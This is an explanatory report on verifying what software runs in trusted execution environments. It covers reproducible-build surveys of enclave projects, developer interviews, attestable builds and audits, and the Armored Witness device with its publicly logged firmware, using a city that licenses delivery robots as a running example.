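The finding that 88 systems lacked basic materials is much firmer, because it comes from a direct count and needs no statistical test.

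### Missing build details

The three systems that matched with help had the same problem: their developers had not written down everything that affected the build.

CCF is Microsoft's framework for applications that several parties run jointly. Microsoft's Confidential Ledger service still uses the SGX version. The team compiled version 5.0.6 without difficulty but got the wrong measurement. The measurement depended on the path of the source code folder, and the instructions didn't mention the path that Microsoft's automatic build system used. After the developers revealed that path, the team's measurement matched.

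Newer versions of CCF run only on SEV-SNP and come with proper instructions for rebuilding them. Microsoft's *Reproducible Build*, a page of CCF's documentation, describes a file accompanying each release that lists the source revision, the container image to build in, and the snapshot date for other packages. A script reads this file and repeats the build. As with Revelio's build, anyone who rebuilds CCF still has to trust the container image.

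Gramine lets ordinary Linux programs run inside SGX. Its documentation listed Ubuntu 22.04 as suitable for building it, but the developers had built the official release on Debian 11. The team's build matched the official release only after they copied that system, with the same libraries, compiler options and environment settings. For Marblerun, which manages groups of enclaves, the missing information was the build configuration.

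The survey team could not reproduce the build of Ternoa, a blockchain project. The published code didn't compile because some of its libraries depended on others that the build tools couldn't find. The team fixed this by hand and got a working program, but its measurement was wrong. Ternoa's developers replied that they no longer knew all the dependencies of the original build.

This doesn't mean that the builds were random. A build can be repeatable for someone who knows how it was done, even if an outsider without that information can't reproduce it. Solarin and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary packages. When they built each package twice, the two results were identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the collection. But only 52.9% to 87.4% of completed rebuilds without source records matched the published package, even when they ignored differences that don't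 affect how the program runs.

Solarin and colleagues then traced 185 causes of mismatches in 134 packages. In 113 cases (61%), the rebuild used different versions of tools or libraries, or the developers' automatic build system had changed the source or added files. Timestamps accounted for only 18. The researchers also reran the developers' own build scripts on 210 packages, which improved the result for just five. Only one mismatch became an exact match, and in that case the script named the exact version of a build tool.

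A robot maker could avoid most of these failures by having someone who has never worked on the program follow the instructions on an empty computer, and by publishing nothing until the measurements match.

### Certificates and secrets inside the file

Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX are versions of a common web server and a common database that run inside SGX. Their build scripts create a new certificate each time they run, which the server uses to identify itself on encrypted connections. The certificate goes into the file that the processor measures, so every build has a different measurement, even when the developers themselves rerun the same script.

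A certificate's private key creates a second problem. If the build script generates the key, whoever runs the build can keep a copy and later impersonate the server. Anyone who obtains the file can do the same if the key is stored in it unencrypted.

It is better to leave both out of the file. The enclave can make a new key each time it starts and certify it in its signed report, as the planning program on Amazon's servers did, so the measurement stays the same. Trail of Bits notes that the city still has to read the source code, because SGX doesn't stop a program from revealing its own key. Alternatively, the owner can send the enclave a certificate after checking its report.

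Developers often write secrets, such as passwords or keys, directly into the code. Niu and colleagues found insecure practices, including this one, in 61 of their 241 projects. If others are supposed to rebuild the system, its developers then have to either publish the secret or withhold part of the source.

Secret Network is a blockchain whose programs work on encrypted data, with a promise that others can't view what those programs store. Its source code is public, but according to its documentation, operators should use the official SGX file because their own builds won't match. Wilde and colleagues built version 1.14.0 and got a different measurement. They attribute the mismatch to a secret signing key and call the system non-reproducible by design.

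In Secret Network's *Reproducible builds for enclave binaries*, a discussion on the project's code page, a developer gives the same explanation. But another participant points out that SGX's measurement doesn't cover the signature. An outsider could rebuild the program, sign it with a dummy key, and compare the measurement with the one in the official file. Trail of Bits also says the measurement leaves out the signer.

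This objection appears to be right, so the signature alone can't explain why the measurements differed. Either the file contains some other secret, or the build has an ordinary fault such as an unrecorded library version. Nobody outside the project can tell which, and the developers have little reason to investigate as long as the signing key serves as the explanation.

The developer also says that replacing the key would be a huge task because the project would have to re-encrypt all its stored data. This suggests that access to the data depends on who signed the program. If so, the holder of the key could sign a different program that reads everything, and users could detect this with a reproducible build only if they also checked the measurement of the running program.

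Secret Network's newer system for virtual machines does better. Wilde and colleagues reproduced its SEV-SNP measurement from the public instructions. On TDX, only two of the five measurement registers matched. The first was one of them, so a verifier who checked only that register would have seen a match. Wilde and colleagues had to modify the command for calculating the values, but they used the same command on the official release and on their own build, so the change probably didn't cause the mismatches. The developers didn't reply.

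### Mismatches without an explanation

The team wrote to the developers of 20 systems and learned the cause of the mismatch or failed build in nine cases. In the other 11 cases, the developers didn't answer, and the causes remain unknown.

Even a one-bit difference between two builds gives an unrelated hash, so a rebuilder can't tell from a mismatch what went wrong or how close the rebuild came. If a build depends on five unknown settings with four possible values each, only one of the 1,024 combinations gives the right hash, and a rebuilder who has four of the settings right can't tell that from the result.

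If the rebuilder has the released file as well as its measurement, diffoscope can show where that file differs from the rebuilt one. But a different compiler version can change thousands of instructions throughout a program, and the rebuilder still has to guess which version produced the release.

Wilde and colleagues tried to narrow down the causes for two systems, Mystikos and the payment network MobileCoin. The measurement stayed the same when they repeated the build and when they changed the time, the folder and the file system one at a time. These tests rule out four common causes, but they don't show why the official release was different. An unrecorded version of some tool or library is a plausible guess.

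MobileCoin supplies a Docker image for building its enclave. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that outsiders had to use this image to have any chance of a match. The image is hundreds of megabytes and hard to inspect, so even a successful rebuild would have depended partly on trusting MobileCoin that the image was safe.

The measurement of Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX, depended on the folder's path. The team found the original path inside the published file and used it, but the measurement still didn't match. The program's hash on ext4, the usual file system on Linux, also differed from its hash on xfs and btrfs, and correcting the path produced yet another hash. The team couldn't tell whether anything besides the path and the file system affected the result.

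A city in this position can't tell a missing setting from a missing speed cap. But it can refuse to approve the program until the maker, the only party with the information, provides a working build recipe.

### What developers said

To find out why so few systems are reproducible, Wilde and colleagues emailed developers of SGX projects and interviewed 12 of them, one in writing. Half worked at universities and half in industry. Volunteers for a study of reproducibility are probably more interested in it than most developers, so actual interest may be even lower than the interviews suggest. On the other hand, academics often build prototypes that nobody is meant to rely on.

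Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others could repeat published results or get the same output from a program, and only three described making the same file from the same source.

Eight of the developers discussed whether reproducibility matters. Five called it essential for security, and three said that a system without it isn't secure. But only one treated it as a priority in practice, at a company that won't release a version outsiders can't reproduce. Eight said it had little or no priority in their projects. Another developer said companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower".

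Six of the 12 said they didn't control the whole build, which was the most common technical complaint. Often a separate department runs the build servers, and other organisations supply the libraries. A single library that compiles differently each time can make the measurement of everything that includes it unreproducible.

A company, at least, seems able to spare the time needed to make builds reproducible. On one developer's team, an employee assigned to the problem solved it in five to six weeks and also wrote a script that lets users repeat the build. The developer who treats reproducibility as a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development time over the years, with occasional months spent on nothing else.

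The four SEV-SNP matches were for systems on newer TEEs, which measure a whole virtual machine. This suggests that reproducibility is achievable on these TEEs, although one participant thought they make it "virtually impossible to guarantee" because they include so much more code. Turnkey and Flashbots deal with the extra code by keeping their images small.

All eight developers who discussed tools mentioned Docker, but one warned that a Dockerfile usually installs whatever package versions are current. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) tested 2,000 GitHub projects that contained a Dockerfile. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those produced the same image bit for bit when rebuilt. Better build system settings raised that share to about 21%. The rest mostly needed changes by the projects' own developers, who had left logs and temporary files in the image or had not specified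 exact package versions.

### Who should do the rebuilding

Two of the interviewed developers considered reproducibility irrelevant to ordinary users, who will never rebuild anything. One expected most people to rely on a service or a published value. The developer who prioritises reproducibility said that even customers who ask for it lose interest when they learn how much work checking involves, and are then content to see it ticked off a list.

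Wilde and colleagues answer that a few skilled people can do the rebuilding for everyone, and Signal is an example. Trail of Bits explains that the Signal app contains the measurement it expects from the contact discovery server and compares it with the server's signed report, so users don't have to do anything. One outsider who rebuilds the server program can check the value for everybody, provided that the app each user installed contains that value. But Signal has to release a new app whenever it changes the server program. An app could instead fetch approved values from third parties, which is faster but requires trusting them.

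This arrangement works only if someone verifies the builds. Trail of Bits found that hardly anyone does so for SGX. Drexel and colleagues describe a similar problem with Linux packages, which have only a few testing services, most of them run by the Reproducible Builds project itself. They add that the software these services run on should also be reproducible, but isn't yet. Malka and Engelen expect success for Nix to depend on whether trusted outsiders are willing to donate computing time. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach, in which a TEE attests to the build.

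Some companies rebuild their own programs. Monzo's *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* explains that the bank has a second engineer build each program to make sure that the first didn't alter it. This protects Monzo from one dishonest employee or one hacked laptop, but customers still have to trust Monzo because both engineers work for the bank.

Meta is also considering outside reviewers. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026), a talk proposed for an October Linux conference, describes a trial kernel that an auditor, WhatsApp or an external reviewer could rebuild. An external reviewer offers more protection than an employee, but how much more depends on who pays the reviewer and whether the reviewer may publish a mismatch.

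The city could pay a testing laboratory to rebuild each version of the delivery robots' software and publish the result, and let universities or rival companies repeat the work. Wilde and colleagues advise customers to demand reproducibility in their purchasing contracts. A city that licenses robots has more leverage than most customers because it can keep a robot off the pavement until the measurements match.

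One developer pointed out that outsiders can't rebuild an urgent security fix without its source code, but publishing the source before every machine has the update reveals the flaw to attackers. The maker could give the source to the laboratory in confidence, let the robots install the fix once the laboratory has reproduced it, and publish the source a few days later so that others can check the laboratory's work.

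## Attestable builds and proof without rebuilding

A laboratory can verify a robot's program by rebuilding it only if the build produces the same file for everyone and the maker hands over the source code. An attestable build removes the first condition and sometimes the second. The maker runs the build once inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the hash of the finished program. The city checks the signature instead of repeating the build.

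In the toy example with the compilation date, the maker's file had the hash 56, but the city's rebuild had 29. Suppose the source code hashes to 23. A signed statement linking source hash 23 to program hash 56 would let the city use 56 to predict the robot's register value, whatever date is in the file.

Automata Network's TEE Compile, an early tool of this kind, ran builds in Amazon's Nitro enclaves in 2024. The setup in a tutorial on AWS's community site reserves about 20 GB of memory for it.

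### An observer and a sandbox

Compiling a program means running its maker's build scripts, which can run any command. Because attestation covers only what an enclave started with, a hostile script could compile altered code and then replace the recorded source hash with that of the published code. To prevent this, Hugenroth and colleagues' 2025 design runs the scripts in a software sandbox, while a small program called the Enclave Client keeps the records outside it. They would prefer to run the scripts in a second enclave inside the first, but current processors don't allow this.

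A build goes through these steps:

1. A control program on a rented server starts a fresh enclave from a public image.
2. The Enclave Client starts the sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash.
3. The Enclave Client stores this hash and refuses any later one. Only then do the maker's scripts run.
4. When the scripts finish, the sandbox reports the hash of the program.
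5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign both hashes together with the enclave's register values.
6. The maker publishes the program with the signed statement, the control program adds the statement to a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down for good.

The result is:

`statement = sign(PCR0 to PCR2, hash of source, hash of program)`

The sandbox is no longer trustworthy by step 4, but this does no harm. If a script reports a false program hash, the hash won't match the file the city receives.

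However, the statement doesn't limit what the scripts download. If they fetch the latest version of a library, the program may contain code that nobody has reviewed, even though the statement is correct. Hugenroth and colleagues rely on build files that list the hash of each download, and their sandbox can also record all network traffic. The city should reject any build that downloads something without specifying its hash.

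### What the design assumes

In the threat model, an attacker may control the website that hosts the source code, the build service, the cloud company and the network between them, and may have physical access to the server. The city has to trust the TEE and its signing key. It also relies on independent witnesses to watch the log, so that nobody can show different people different versions.

Hugenroth and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They modelled four kinds of attack, including altered source code and an altered build image. Tamarin found a successful attack of each kind when the model left out the relevant checks, and none when it included them. The proof assumes that the TEE works.

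The basic design doesn't keep the source code secret, so attacks that only read the enclave's memory do no harm. An attacker has to interfere while the build is running, which is harder. But an attacker who steals a signing key can sign a statement about a build that never took place. For lesser flaws, the signed report shows which firmware the server had, so the city can reject the affected statements and the maker can build again on a repaired machine.

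Hugenroth and colleagues believe that attestable builds would have prevented two real attacks or made them much harder. In 2020, intruders on SolarWinds' build server added a back door to the company's network management software without changing the source repository. In 2024, an attacker hid a malicious file in the release archive of XZ Utils, a compression tool, but not in its repository. With attestable builds, the XZ Utils attacker would have had to put the file in the repository, where it would be visible, but somebody would still have had to notice it.

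### Build times

The prototype uses Nitro enclaves and works with GitHub Actions, a popular build service. Developers typically have to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration. The team chose difficult software for its tests, including five Debian packages that were still unreproducible, the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang. All of it compiled without changes to the source code.

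The table gives the average time for the build step of five projects, in seconds.

| Project | Ordinary server with sandbox | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| libsodium (encryption library) | 23 | 22 | 95 |
| iPXE (network start-up software) | 53 | 49 | 196 |
| Neovim (text editor) | 185 | 167 | 312 |
| Linux kernel, compiled with GCC | 273 | 279 | 534 |
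| Clang | 3,211 | 3,784 | 4,749 |

Some small projects compiled faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all files in memory. Starting the enclave added 42 seconds on average, but a build service can avoid this delay by starting some enclaves in advance. Building all 11 projects took 1 hour 22 minutes on the ordinary server. It took 14% longer in the enclave with the standard sandbox and 62% longer with the hardened one.

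Hugenroth and colleagues emphasise the 14% for the standard sandbox, but the 62% for the hardened one is more relevant to a city that distrusts the maker. The hardened sandbox intercepts every request that a build script makes to the kernel. In the standard one, a script that exploits a kernel flaw might reach the Enclave Client and falsify the source hash. Clang accounts for most of the total build time, so the totals don't show how much the slowdown varies between programs. iPXE, for example, took almost four times as long in the hardened sandbox. Still, a few extra minutes matter little for a program that the city approves once per release.

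### Kettle

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source build system from Confidential.ai that runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD or Intel processors. The result is signed with the chip maker's key, whereas with Nitro the company that runs the server signs the report.

Kettle writes a document that lists the source revision, every library, the compiler and the finished files, in a standard format that other security tools can read. It then puts the document's hash and a nonce into the hardware report's 64-byte field for data supplied by programs. The city first checks the report's signature and the measurement of the build system. It then hashes the document and compares the result with the hash in the report. Finally, it compares the program's hash with the one in the document.

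The document also contains the root of a hash tree over all the inputs, like the tree that dm-verity uses for disk blocks. A maker can use the tree to prove that a program includes the patched version of one library without naming the other libraries.

A maker can also hide its source code from whoever runs the build server. The virtual machine puts a new encryption key in a signed report. The maker encrypts the source code with that key and sends it only if the report shows that the machine is running a genuine copy of Kettle.

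Kettle has no inner sandbox. Arko and Asad list one as future work, along with tighter limits on what build scripts can do, and they argue that the chain of hashes holds without those limits. That seems right if the maker is honest and only the server's operator is suspect. But a dishonest maker could submit altered source code with a script that takes control of the virtual machine and has the processor sign a document naming the published source code instead. The measurement would still be correct because the genuine build system did start, so a city that distrusts the maker should wait for the sandbox.

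A smaller weakness is that Kettle identifies source code by Git's SHA-1 hashes. Arko and Asad record one hash for the revision and another for its file tree, and argue that an attacker would need to produce collisions in both at once. This looks too optimistic, because Git calculates both from the hashes of individual files, so swapping one file for another with the same SHA-1 hash would leave both unchanged. Hashing every file with a stronger function, which Arko and Asad also suggest, would solve the problem.

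Arko and Asad report no build times, so it isn't possible to compare Kettle's speed with that of the earlier prototype.

### Certificates for secret source code

Robot makers, like armed forces, often want to keep their code secret. The city can then confirm that a program with a certain hash is running, but not what the program does. An attestable build alone doesn't help, because it only links that hash to the hash of source code the city can't read.

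Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, adds a second TEE program that examines the source code and certifies the result. The builder certifies the hashes of the source code and build settings together with the measurement of the finished program. The auditor certifies the same two hashes together with the audit it ran and the verdict. In the toy example, with build settings that hash to 8, the certificates might contain:

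| | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 23 | 23 |
| Build settings | 8 | 8 |
| Program | 56 | |
| Audit | | Proof that the speed never exceeds the cap |
| Verdict | | Passed |

The city joins them as follows:

1. It calculates the measurements of the builder and the auditor from their public releases, and checks both certificates against these and against the hardware maker's signature.
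2. It checks that both certificates contain 23 and 8.
3. It asks the robot for a signed report and checks that the measured program is 56.

The city now knows that the robot started a program built from source code that passed the audit, though the city has seen neither the source code nor the program. If the maker had audited harmless code and built something else, the source hashes would differ. If the operator had installed another program, the robot's report wouldn't contain 56.

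Imamura's method works with any device that can sign a report of the software it started, including one with an ordinary TPM, so the robot itself doesn't need a TEE. The maker needs only one pair of certificates for a whole fleet that runs the same program.

How much the city learns depends on the audit. A formal proof establishes a stated property under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that test. An AI model can also review the code, but the maker then has to disclose the prompts. Imamura warns that a maker can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the city should decide in advance which audits it requires.

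The hashes also keep a file secret only if nobody can guess its contents. If the only unknown in a settings file were a speed cap between 1 and 30 km/h, anyone could hash all 30 versions and see which one matches.

The prototype covers only the audit certificate and doesn't test the build certificate or the joining of the two. It runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security faults in Python code, inside Intel's SGX and links the result to the hash of the script.

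In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar method for AI models, in which a TEE certifies a model's score on a safety test together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this after an accident to prove in court that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in a Nitro enclave, which has no graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with TEE support to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary inference.

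### Comparison with reproducible builds

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for developers | Remove every cause of variation and keep new ones out | Usually change a few lines of configuration |
| Time to check a release | As long as a build | Almost none |
| Secrecy | Rebuilders need the source code | Source code can stay secret |
| Dependence on hardware makers | Rebuilders can use any suitable machines | The TEE's maker could forge a statement |
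| One compromised builder | Its result differs from the others | Its false statement looks genuine |

Attestable builds save the most effort for software that may never be reproducible, such as a phone's system image with a start-up program that a separate device signs during the build. An attestable build can include that signing step unchanged. Developers still have to write complete build instructions, because each enclave starts from the same image and has none of the extra files on a developer's own computer.

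Checking is fast only after the city has approved the builder, and that approval takes longer. Once approved, the same builder can serve many programs and makers.

With attestable builds, the city must trust the maker of the build server's processor as well as the maker of the robot's chip, which it already trusts. If one company makes both, a single flaw could undermine both the build statement and the robot's report.

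The last row of the table seems the most important. When three parties rebuild a program and an intruder controls one of them, a result that differs from the other two gives them something to investigate. A single attestable builder produces only one result, so there is nothing to compare it with. A maker can check a transparency log for statements about builds it never ran, but a maker that forged a statement itself won't report it. Imamura cites an attack that extracted signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000, and recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor. This advice applies especially to the robots' maker, which shouldn't run the build on its own premises.

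Mathematical proof could in principle replace trust in hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to compiling. These proofs show others that a computation was done correctly without making them repeat it or revealing its secret inputs. The city could then check a build as quickly as it would an attestable build, but without a chip maker's signature. Imamura considers current general-purpose proof systems impractical for work as heavy as a full software build, because they need more computing resources as the computation becomes more complex.

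### Checking the builder

An attestable build is only as trustworthy as the builder's image. If the robots' maker supplied that image, it could include a corrupted compiler. The hardware would still sign a correct statement containing the image's measurement, but the city would again have a hash without knowing what software it identifies.

Somebody therefore has to connect the builder's measurement to code that people can inspect. In the prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues, the image includes the compilers, so its measurement covers them too. They recommend making the first image with reproducible builds, starting from as little code as possible, but leave that work for later. Kettle already does this with StageX's packages. Anyone can rebuild its image from public source code and calculate the measurement that a genuine copy should report. Discussing Meta's kernel for WhatsApp, Lilly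 similarly argues that reproducibility is good practice for an ordinary kernel but "foundational" for one in a TEE.

Imamura would also accept a builder whose compiled files are public, even if nobody can reproduce them. The city could calculate the measurement from those files, but it would have to look for back doors in machine code, which is much harder than looking for them in source code. A reproducible builder seems worth the extra work, since only one system has to be reproducible for many programs to benefit.

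Even a reproducible builder can contain a compiler with Thompson's back door. If somebody discovers the back door later, software makers can use the log to find which of their programs came from that builder, then withdraw and rebuild them.

### Using both methods

Developers can mix the two methods within one system. A robot's image might consist mostly of reproducible Debian packages, with attestable builds for the few packages whose builds still vary. The city would rebuild the reproducible packages and check signatures for the rest.

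If the whole program is reproducible, the maker can run the same build in TEEs from several companies, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. The city accepts the program only if every statement contains the same hash. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the result is safe as long as any one of the companies' TEEs is sound, and the city doesn't have to know which one. Without a reproducible build, the hashes would differ even if every builder were honest. However, one faulty or hostile builder can block a release by reporting a different hash.

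Attestation can also make rebuilders more credible. As with the StageX maintainers' signatures, a customer can't tell whether a laboratory ran the build or just copied the published hash. If the laboratory rebuilds the program in a TEE, the TEE's signed statement is evidence that the build took place. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) likewise notes that matching files don't show how the build ran, and proposes attesting the build environment and the build itself.

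Reproducibility also helps when a certificate becomes invalid early. If researchers find a flaw in the build server's processor, its maker may revoke trust in the old firmware, which invalidates the certificates signed under it. The robot maker then has to repeat the build on a repaired machine. If the new file differs by even a date, its measurement no longer matches the robots already in use, and every robot needs the new file. Imamura explains that with a reproducible build, the measurement stays the same and only the certificate has to change.

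## Armored Witness, a small device with publicly logged firmware

Nearly all the systems so far run on servers, where a cloud company controls access to the hardware, but Armored Witness is a small circuit board that volunteers look after. Anyone can rebuild its firmware, the software that a device stores permanently and runs when it starts. The device installs only firmware that its makers have entered in a public log. A robot maker could use the same method to assure the city that no operator secretly gets a special version.

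Google's TrustFabric team runs the devices as part of transparency.dev, a project that develops open-source tools for public logs. The project's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted "custodians" hold 15 of the devices. The devices check that other organisations run their logs honestly, so the team had good reason to make the devices easy to check too.

### Three programs and no Linux

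The hardware is a version of the USB armory Mk II, a tiny open-source computer, with a network socket and an ARM processor made by NXP. The processor's security feature, TrustZone, has no built-in remote attestation, so Armored Witness relies on checks inside the device and inspections by its custodian.

It starts in stages:

1. Read-only code in the processor checks the bootloader's signature and starts it.
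2. The bootloader checks the operating system and starts it.
3. The operating system checks the "applet", the program that does the device's actual work, and starts it.

transparency.dev's *ArmoredWitness Trusted OS* (2023) explains that the operating system and the applet both run on TrustZone's protected side, but the applet has fewer privileges. Each release of the operating system needs signatures from two different keys, and the bootloader contains the public half of both.

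This operating system is much smaller in scope than Linux. It is a single Go program built with a framework called TamaGo. A Go program normally relies on an operating system to allocate memory, read files and send network traffic. WithSecure's *TamaGo* (2024) describes a modified version of Go whose programs run directly on the processor, together with Go packages that control particular processors and boards. The developers wanted programs to run without depending on an operating system or C code. C requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and attackers have often broken into devices by exploiting mistakes in how this was done. Go prevents most of those mistakes automatically.

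Unlike EnclaveOS, Armored Witness has no Linux kernel to review. Reviewers must instead read TamaGo's code for controlling the hardware, which far fewer people use and test than Linux. The three programs are also fairly large (about 3, 14 and 17 MB on one test device), partly because Go copies every library a program uses into the program.

### From tagged source to an installed update

ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* shows the log entry for a test release of the applet from March 2024. The developers gave the source revision a version label, or tag. Their build server compiled that revision and wrote a manifest, a short text file containing the tag, the exact source revision, the TamaGo version (1.22.0), 11 build settings and the SHA-256 hash of the finished firmware. The server signed the manifest, and the release process added it to the log. The firmware went into a public store, filed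 under its hash.

Several build settings are public keys that the build embeds in the firmware, so rebuilding it with a different key produces a different file. Many of the rebuilds in the survey by Wilde and colleagues failed because details of this kind were missing. For Armored Witness, the log entry also serves as the build recipe, and nobody can change it afterwards.

When the device finds an update, it assembles a "proof bundle" containing the firmware, its manifest, the manifest's position in the log, a signed summary of the log called a checkpoint, and a proof that connects the manifest to the checkpoint. Before installing anything, the operating system checks that:

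- the log's key signed the checkpoint
- the proof leads from the manifest to the checkpoint
- the firmware's hash matches the one in the manifest.

The device stores the bundle next to the firmware. At every start, the bootloader checks the operating system's bundle and the operating system checks the applet's. The updater can't replace the bootloader, and somebody has to move a switch on the underside of the board to start the device from recovery firmware. According to the project, an attacker therefore can't start unlogged firmware without the custodian noticing.

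An old release with a known flaw would still have a valid proof. To block such releases, the firmware uses a tamper-resistant part of the storage chip to record the highest version that has started successfully. It halts if the version now starting is older.

### A log with four entries

A hash tree saves readers from having to download a log's whole list of releases on each visit to check that nobody has edited it. It resembles the tree that dm-verity uses for disk blocks, except that the log's tree keeps growing.

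Suppose the robot maker's log has four entries, one for each release of the control program, and their manifests hash to 15, 62, 27 and 51. The toy rule (10a + b) mod 97 combines them in pairs:

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 10 × 15 + 62 = 212 | 18 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 10 × 27 + 51 = 321 | 30 |
| Root | 10 × 18 + 30 = 210 | 16 |

The checkpoint states that the log has four entries and the root 16, and the log's operator signs it.

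A robot about to install release 3 can check that the release is in the log without seeing the other entries. The release's manifest hashes to 27, and the maker sends the robot the numbers 51 and 18. The robot combines 27 with 51 to get 30, then 18 with 30 to get 16, which matches the checkpoint.

The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only about one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool* (2025) shows a real proof for the newest entry in a log of 50. It contains three hashes: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the 16 entries before those two, and one for the first 32.

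**Proof that the log only grew.** Before release 4, the log had three entries. The third had no partner, so it joined the first pair directly, and the root was 13 (10 × 18 + 27 = 207). The city kept that checkpoint and now sees the root 16. To prove that the first three entries haven't changed, the operator sends 18, 27 and 51. The city recalculates the old root, 13, from 18 and 27, then calculates the new root, 16, from all three numbers. Since the same 18 and 27 are used in both calculations, the new log contains everything in the old one, in the same order.

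If the operator had altered entry 2 from 62 to 63, the first pair would give 19 instead of 18, and the old root would come out as 23 instead of 13. With a real hash function, the operator can't find any numbers that produce both the old root and the root of the altered log.

### How witnesses prevent two histories

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing them to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose the maker prepares a version without the speed cap for one delivery company, and that version's manifest hashes to 88. The maker shows the company's robots a log with the entries 15, 62, 27 and 88, which has the root 53. Everyone else sees 51 as the fourth entry and 16 as the root. Both logs grew correctly from the root 13, so the robots and the city each get valid proofs.

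Witnesses are outside parties who countersign checkpoints. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only if it receives proof that the log grew from that checkpoint. After signing a checkpoint for four entries with the root 16, it won't sign one for four entries with the root 53. If the robots accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed, the maker can't use the private log. The 15 Armored Witness devices act as witnesses and send their signatures to a public server that collects them.

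Witnesses need very little computing power because they store one checkpoint per log and never read the entries. They would therefore sign a log full of malicious firmware, as long as entries were only added and never changed or removed.

In a December 2025 tutorial on transparency.dev's blog, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda builds a log whose users require signatures from two of three witnesses. He writes that a split view would take a whole quorum of dishonest witnesses, which here means two. This is true if somebody compares the latest checkpoints of all the witnesses. But if the city accepts any two signatures, as the robots do, one dishonest witness is enough. The maker can get one honest witness to sign the public log, the other honest witness to sign the private one, and the dishonest witness to sign both.

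More generally, suppose users accept any k signatures from n witnesses. Two histories need 2k signatures in total, and an honest witness signs only one history, so the number of dishonest witnesses must be at least:

`2k − n`

If a policy requires 12 of 15 witnesses, nine would have to cheat to allow a split view. Valsorda also mentions a policy of 3 out of 10, which helps keep a log running when some witnesses are offline. That policy would allow a split view even if every witness were honest, unless somebody compared their checkpoints.

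The witnesses must also be independent of each other. The 15 devices have different custodians, but TrustFabric writes their software, and transparency.dev acknowledges that the network relies on a single team's reputation. Other organisations have begun to offer witnesses, including the two described in Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, though Geomys warns that its witness is likely to run into bugs. In April 2026, transparency.dev listed Google's cloud witnesses as suitable only for development and staging, with a production version still in preparation.

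The installation checks that the project lists for Armored Witness require the log's signature but not a witness's. Whoever holds the log's key could therefore, in principle, show one device a private log. The custodian can still discover this by inspecting the device.

### Rebuilding every release

Anyone can run the project's rebuilding program, which monitors the log for new manifests. For each one, it downloads the source revision, checks that the tag points to that revision, compiles the firmware, and compares the firmware's hash with the one in the manifest. A Dockerfile provides a suitable build environment.

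ArmoredWitness publishes the output of a February 2024 run covering entries 125 to 128. The results appear about a second apart, so checking a small program takes very little time. Three of the four entries matched. Entry 126, a version of the recovery firmware, did not match. Its manifest listed a hash beginning d59b, but the rebuilt file's hash began b7e3.

Entry 127 is another release of the recovery firmware, from a different source revision. Its manifest lists the same b7e3 hash that the rebuild of entry 126 produced, so the two revisions compile to the same file, and the firmware published under entry 126 must have come from different source code, settings or tools. The developers may have noticed a mistake and released a corrected version, but they give no cause. They couldn't delete the bad entry, so anyone can still investigate it.

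The installation checks don't depend on the result of a rebuild, so a device would accept firmware that doesn't match the rebuild if the signatures and proofs were valid. The log makes it possible for somebody to catch the mismatch, but the rebuilder has to report it.

TrustFabric wrote both the firmware and the program that rebuilds it, so outsiders should run that program themselves and ideally write their own. The Go language has an outside auditor, Source Spotter, which has audited Go's public log of software packages since 2020 and now also rebuilds the Go compiler and its related tools. Its operator, who writes at agwa.name, helped develop Debian's tools for reproducible builds and doesn't work for Google.

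### A special version for one target

A robot maker's signature is just as valid on a special version for one customer as on the ordinary release. A Google prototype for firmware logs states the remedy as a goal: the publisher, the devices and outside researchers should all see the same list of firmware, and devices shouldn't install anything that isn't on it. The maker then has these options:

| What the maker does with the special version | Who can notice |
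|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the log | The robot, which rejects it |
| Logs it under the ordinary source revision | Anyone who rebuilds it |
| Logs it under its true source revision | Anyone who reads the new entry and the source |
| Logs it in a private copy of the log | Witnesses, who refuse to sign |
| Gives everyone the same program, with a rule that applies to one serial number | Anyone who reads the source closely |

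The log is no help with the last option, because every robot gets the same file.

The table is also correct only if the robot really makes the checks, and the maker wrote the software that makes them. The Armored Witness team admits that it could have a secret tool for installing firmware that makes no checks. It therefore gives custodians a program for inspecting their own devices. The custodian unplugs the device, moves its switch and connects the device to a computer. The processor then starts recovery firmware sent by the computer instead of the firmware in storage, so a malicious program in storage cannot run and hide itself. The computer copies the three stored programs, hashes them, and looks for their manifests in the log.

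In a sample inspection, the three proof bundles came from when the log had 42, 49 and 50 entries. The tool checked that each bundle's checkpoint was consistent with the current log. This check also exposes a private log if the custodian's computer receives the public one.

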